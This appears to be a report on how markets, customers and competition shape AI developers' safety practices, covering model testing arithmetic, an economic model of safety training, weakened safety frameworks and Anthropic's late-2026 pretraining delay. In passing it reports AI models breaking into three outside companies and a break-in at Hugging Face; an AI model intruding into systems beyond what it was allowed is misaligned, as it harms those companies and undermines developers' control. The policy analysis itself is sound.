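Business customers are in a better position than individuals because they can test a model before they buy it and write their own requirements into the contract. If a hospital asks a model 3,000 typical questions and finds no dangerous answers, it can be about 95% confident that the model gives such answers to fewer than one question in 1,000. If staff ask a million questions a year, that could still mean up to 1,000 dangerous answers, so the hospital might want more tests or a doctor to check the answers. Tests like these are good at finding common errors but almost useless for finding very rare ones. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in ten million uses, the hospital would need about 30 million trials.

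A contract can make a developer report security breaches within a day, delete the customer's data, or pay for losses that its model causes. Such terms give the developer a reason to prevent harm that the customer would otherwise have to pay for, including some harm to third parties. For example, a hospital that may have to compensate patients will try to protect them. Neither side has a financial reason to protect people whom neither will ever have to compensate. Large buyers can also ask for fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did.

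Anthropic says that its emphasis on safety attracts business customers, and it has many of them. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders in which Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the business market. Menlo Ventures, the venture capital firm that ran the survey, is an investor in Anthropic. Apptopia also reports that Claude's share of the business market is much larger than its share of consumer app users, which is roughly 17%.

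This could be because safety attracts businesses or because Claude is better at the work they need. Zou found that Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, although only 7% of people used it as their main assistant overall. Programming is one of the main uses of AI that businesses pay for. Businesses may also value a kind of safety that is hard to separate from quality. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts, and it may call this safety even if it has no view on whether AI could help cause a pandemic.

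Spending data suggest that price matters too. Willison (2026) discusses estimates based on the bills of 70,000 companies that use cards from the finance firm Ramp. In July 2026, 28% of their spending on Anthropic's models went to Opus 4.8 and only 8% to Fable 5, which Willison thinks supports the idea that Fable's price made it less popular. Both models come from Anthropic, so its reputation can't explain the difference. But the data don't show why these companies chose Anthropic over OpenAI. A better test of whether safety affects customers' choices would be whether businesses bought less from Anthropic after it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies.

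Few large companies publicly commit to using AI safely. Just Capital reviewed 1,002 of the largest companies based in the United States and found that 23% disclosed an AI policy that mentioned protecting personal data, 14% disclosed one that mentioned human oversight, and 10% disclosed one that addressed harm, deception or manipulation. The most common of these three commitments, protecting personal data, covers the failure most likely to lead a company's own customers to sue it. Nearly half of the companies disclosed nothing on any of the nine subjects Just Capital checked. Some companies may still set strict terms in private contracts.

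### From the buyer back to the developer

Many businesses don't just use a developer's model but build their own products on it. Tsoy's model, from October 2026, traces how their fear of accidents affects the safety training that the developer does. The businesses could be the travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice. In this game, the provider trains its model and then bargains over fees, before the agencies add their own training and compete for customers. Everyone anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the game backwards, starting with sales. What accidents cost an agency, for each unit it sells, is

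cost of accidents = b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the number of training examples the agency collects, and n is the number from the provider. The provider's examples are less relevant to travel, so ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth only 100 of the agency's own. The cost with minimal training is b, and β measures how quickly training reduces that cost. If β is 1, doubling the effective number of examples halves the cost.

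Each agency adds examples until another one would cost more than it saves, so it aims for the same total whatever the provider has done. Suppose that total is 500. If the provider's training is worth 100 examples, each agency adds 400. If it is worth 300, each agency adds 200, and the finished chatbot is no safer. The provider makes the chatbot safer only if its training is worth more than 500 examples; up to that point, more training just saves the agencies money.

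The agencies' target is higher than would be best for the industry's total profit, because each agency counts the customers it takes from rivals as a gain, while for the industry as a whole they cancel out. With m agencies, an agency's own benefit from lower costs is larger than the industry's by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. For five agencies with fairly similar products, so that γ is 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If β is 1, each agency then aims for about 1.9 times as much training as would maximise the industry's profit. When γ is close to 0, the agencies aren't really competing and the excess disappears.

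Training beyond the level that maximizes the industry's profit may not be too much for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes consumers' benefit from buying holidays but leaves out the harm they suffer from accidents. When Tsoy includes that harm, the best amount of training can rise or fall, because more training makes each use of the chatbot safer but also makes the chatbot cheaper to run, so agencies sell more holidays, creating more chances for accidents.

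The provider has the opposite problem, since it receives only part of the value of its safety training. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and bargaining gives it 40% of the gains. If ρ is 0.5, it will do only 16% as much training as would be best for the industry, because training examples have diminishing returns and the amount it chooses is proportional to the square of its share. As long as the agencies make up the difference, the shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe.

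Tsoy argues that more competition between providers wouldn't fix this. An agency with a second provider to turn to could negotiate a lower fee, but the amount of safety training would stay the same. A contract that moved existing liability for accidents from the agencies to the provider wouldn't help either, because the provider would raise its fees to cover it. These results depend on the model's assumptions, including that the agencies are all alike and that no agency can use AI to drive the others out of business.

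In an earlier model, described in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that a weak safety requirement for the businesses that adapt a provider's AI can make the finished product less safe. The provider spends less on safety because it knows those businesses will have to meet the minimum anyway. A large buyer might cause the same effect if it set a low safety standard for its software suppliers but none for the AI developer behind them. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

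The argument would be hard to extend to catastrophic risks, which Tsoy leaves out. The agencies invest in safety partly because training on more examples predictably makes ordinary accidents rarer. But they have no record of catastrophes, so they can't estimate how much training would prevent one.

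## How developers respond, and what their rivals do

A developer under pressure can change its practice, change only how the practice looks, or wait for people to lose interest. Waiting often costs little. Suppose a scandal costs a developer $20 million in the first month, and the monthly loss then halves each month as people forget. The losses total $40 million, so a developer that cares only about profit won't pay $60 million for a safeguard that would end them. If the loss stayed at $20 million a month, the safeguard would pay for itself in three months. So how long pressure lasts can matter more than how strong it is at first.

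All three responses may begin with the same kind of announcement, so outsiders have to look at what follows.

| Response | What the developer might do | Evidence for this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its practice | Lets outside evaluators examine its unreleased models | Outsiders can confirm the change, it costs the developer something, and it continues after the publicity ends |
| Changes the appearance | Publishes a policy full of "may" and "where appropriate" | Staff work exactly as they did before |
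| Waits | Promises a review with no deadline | A year later, the review has changed nothing |

OpenAI changed its practice when it backed down on non-disparagement terms, and former staff could check this by speaking freely. Anthropic's decision to give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*) is also fairly easy to check, because the evaluators can complain if the company shuts them out.

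Warnings about AI are much weaker evidence. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both warned in published papers that AI was advancing faster than regulation. In the same fortnight, both released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). The warnings may have been sincere, but they didn't require either company to do anything differently.

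A developer may make a real change for reasons unrelated to market pressure. Sam Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An accident like that gives a developer a reason to stop even if no employee, investor or customer objects.

### When caution helps a rival

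If a developer slows down, some of its staff, money and customers may move to a faster rival. This is called displacement, and it can raise the total risk.

Two hypothetical developers, Careful and Fast, each do 50 units of work a year on advanced models. Each unit of Careful's work adds 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each unit of Fast's adds 0.04. Careful then cuts its work to 30 units to leave time for more tests. Researchers who want to build the most capable models may leave for Fast, as may investors who want growth and customers who want the best product.

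| What happens | Risk from Careful | Risk from Fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful hasn't slowed down | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Careful slows, and none of the lost work moves to Fast | 0.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Half of it moves | 0.6% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| All of it moves | 0.6% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| All of it moves, but Fast copies the tests and cuts its risk per unit by a quarter | 0.6% | 2.1% | 2.7% |

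Without imitation, the total risk falls only if

share of the lost work that moves < Careful's risk per unit / Fast's risk per unit

In this example, the total risk rises if more than half of the work moves to Fast. If Fast were ten times as dangerous as Careful, the total would rise once more than a tenth of the work moved. Imitation can make up for a lot of displacement. Even if all the work moved, Fast would only have to cut its risk per unit by a seventh to bring the total back to 3%.

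Total risk is also more likely to fall if Fast can't get enough chips to use its new staff and money, or if the extra tests make Careful's remaining work safer. Displacement reduces risk when people leave the more dangerous company. If 20 units of work moved from Fast to Careful, total risk would fall from 3% to 2.6%. Displacement is a problem mainly when caution makes a developer slower and the people it depends on care more about speed than caution.

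Axios compares the developers' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all of them slowed down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A report summarised by Fudan University says that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. It says a pause should therefore cover well-resourced laboratories in several countries, and they should be able to verify that the others have stopped.

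### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped that imitation by rivals would outweigh displacement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei describes this "race to the top" as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and may have to match its practices to compete for staff.

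When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei says he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

Amodei's account matches what an anonymous employee of an AI developer said in 2023 about recruiters passing on candidates' requests. But neither of them named a practice that a rival had adopted as a result, and Amodei has a stake in the theory because it justifies his company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but worries that it may mislead rivals, because candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practice.

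Amodei says Anthropic can influence its rivals more if it has the leading models, but he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks the first race doesn't justify the second, because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also notes that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this but thinks it would be less effective.

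Safety frameworks are the best available test of the claim that AI developers imitate their rivals. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul AI summit. This looks like imitation, although the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

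The other nine frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied came out after companies had made their pledge to governments in Seoul. Several appeared in February 2025, when the deadline fell. If competition for staff and customers had been the main cause, so many companies would have had no obvious reason to publish in the same month. Most likely, Anthropic provided a model and governments got most of the other companies to copy it.

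Companies can also copy a rival's framework more easily than its substance, and the median framework scored only 18% in SaferAI's comparison. But Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of their 65 criteria, the best framework came from outside the five leading developers. G42 promised yearly external audits of its compliance with its framework, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. Companies with less capable models may find such promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out.

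### Commitments that weakened

Developers can also follow each other towards weaker promises. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts will test its safeguards | No such commitment; xAI "may" show outside experts unredacted documents |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It "may" notify law enforcement |
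| Google DeepMind | Warning threshold for models that speed up AI research substantially, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that oversee safety | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | Doesn't use rivals' risks to justify a release | Can justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with rivals |

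Neither company clearly explained the changes. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may have learned that its original promise was badly designed. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason.

Judging a model's risk against that of rivals' models is especially worrying because it can lower standards across the industry. If two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts 10% more risk than the other's latest model poses, the tenth release will be about 2.6 times as risky as the model they started with. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that a fixed standard could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore it.

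In its February 2026 revision, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. It had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It now argued that the world could become less safe if it stopped while less careful developers carried on. Whether this displacement argument is correct depends on how much work would move to rivals and how much more dangerous those rivals are.

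Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's public explanation as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks openly, but the Center for AI Safety gave the dropped promise as one reason to call Anthropic unsafe. Both have a point, because the explanation lets people judge the decision, but a company that will pause only if others do sets a weaker example for its rivals. The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, because it let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

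### The delay of November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic did slow part of its work unilaterally. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He said the delay was meant to hold Anthropic to a "higher standard of safety" and that no incident had prompted it, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

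Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable.

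Pressure on Anthropic was unusually strong at the time. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so the timing doesn't show whether the critics had any effect.

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.86% at $106.45, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reports that some people in the market thought investors were rewarding caution. But bargain-hunters may also have been buying, because the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and several cybersecurity companies' shares rose by 8% to 12% that day.

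The shares were already volatile. They had risen 10.98% on the trading day before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). They beat the Nasdaq by almost 9 points that day and by just over 14 points on the day of the announcement, so the 14-point gap can't be used to measure how much investors valued the delay. Investors probably didn't punish the delay severely, though, since other news would have had to push the shares up even further to hide it. They may also worry much less about a six-week delay by one company than about an industry-wide slowdown, which they reacted badly to in September.

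Anthropic's rivals have been more willing to praise a slower pace than to adopt one alone. When Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed the idea two days earlier. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead when it made the proposal. A general slowdown may be easier to accept for the leader than for a company that still has to catch up, so a delay that reduces Anthropic's lead is better evidence of sincerity than the essay.

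Anthropic's six-week delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities only briefly, because it applies to one training run and the company's research continues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a median postponement of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors.

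| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

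The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). They are based on the AI Futures Project's model, so the estimates aren't independent, and all are very uncertain. In the model, waiting adds little delay because researchers keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hopes that pacing will add a year or two, far more than any of these measures would.

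Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier likened Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day offer, he changed the 50 to 85.

That criticism is fair if the aim is to buy time, but six weeks of work by another 100 people could make the weights much harder to steal. Outsiders could judge the delay by whether those employees are still doing safety work next summer, whether Anthropic sets out its goals before training starts, and whether the company's internal evaluators confirm that it met them. If training just starts in January and the staff return to their previous work, the delay will look more cosmetic.

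### Voluntary steps and common rules

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pauses that developers announced last summer a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* likewise thought competition kept each company from slowing down alone. A rule that binds every developer removes much of the problem, because staff and customers who want a less careful company cannot switch to one.

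Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that only governments can set such a minimum and so protect a responsible developer from careless competitors. Private bodies have often handled technical coordination well, as when American railways agreed on time zones and track gauges. But each railway gained from using the same time as the others, whereas an AI developer may gain by carrying on while its rivals slow down.

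Developers may also be unable to agree on a slowdown among themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

Hadfield and Freedman add that voluntary measures can make laws less likely by creating an appearance of accountability. This is plausible, but safety frameworks are a counterexample. Anthropic wrote one voluntarily, governments persuaded other developers to do the same, and California and the EU then based legal duties on these frameworks. The use of outside evaluators may become a legal duty in the same way, since Amodei says that a White House accord now recommends steps like Anthropic's for the whole industry.

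Laws based on voluntary practices can have the same weaknesses as those practices. In California, for example, a developer that has replaced "will" with "may" in its framework is less likely to be fined, because it has committed to less. Market pressure can lead developers to adopt practices that legislators then copy, but legislators still have to decide how strict the requirements should be.

A national law could also let work shift to developers in other countries. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may still be good.
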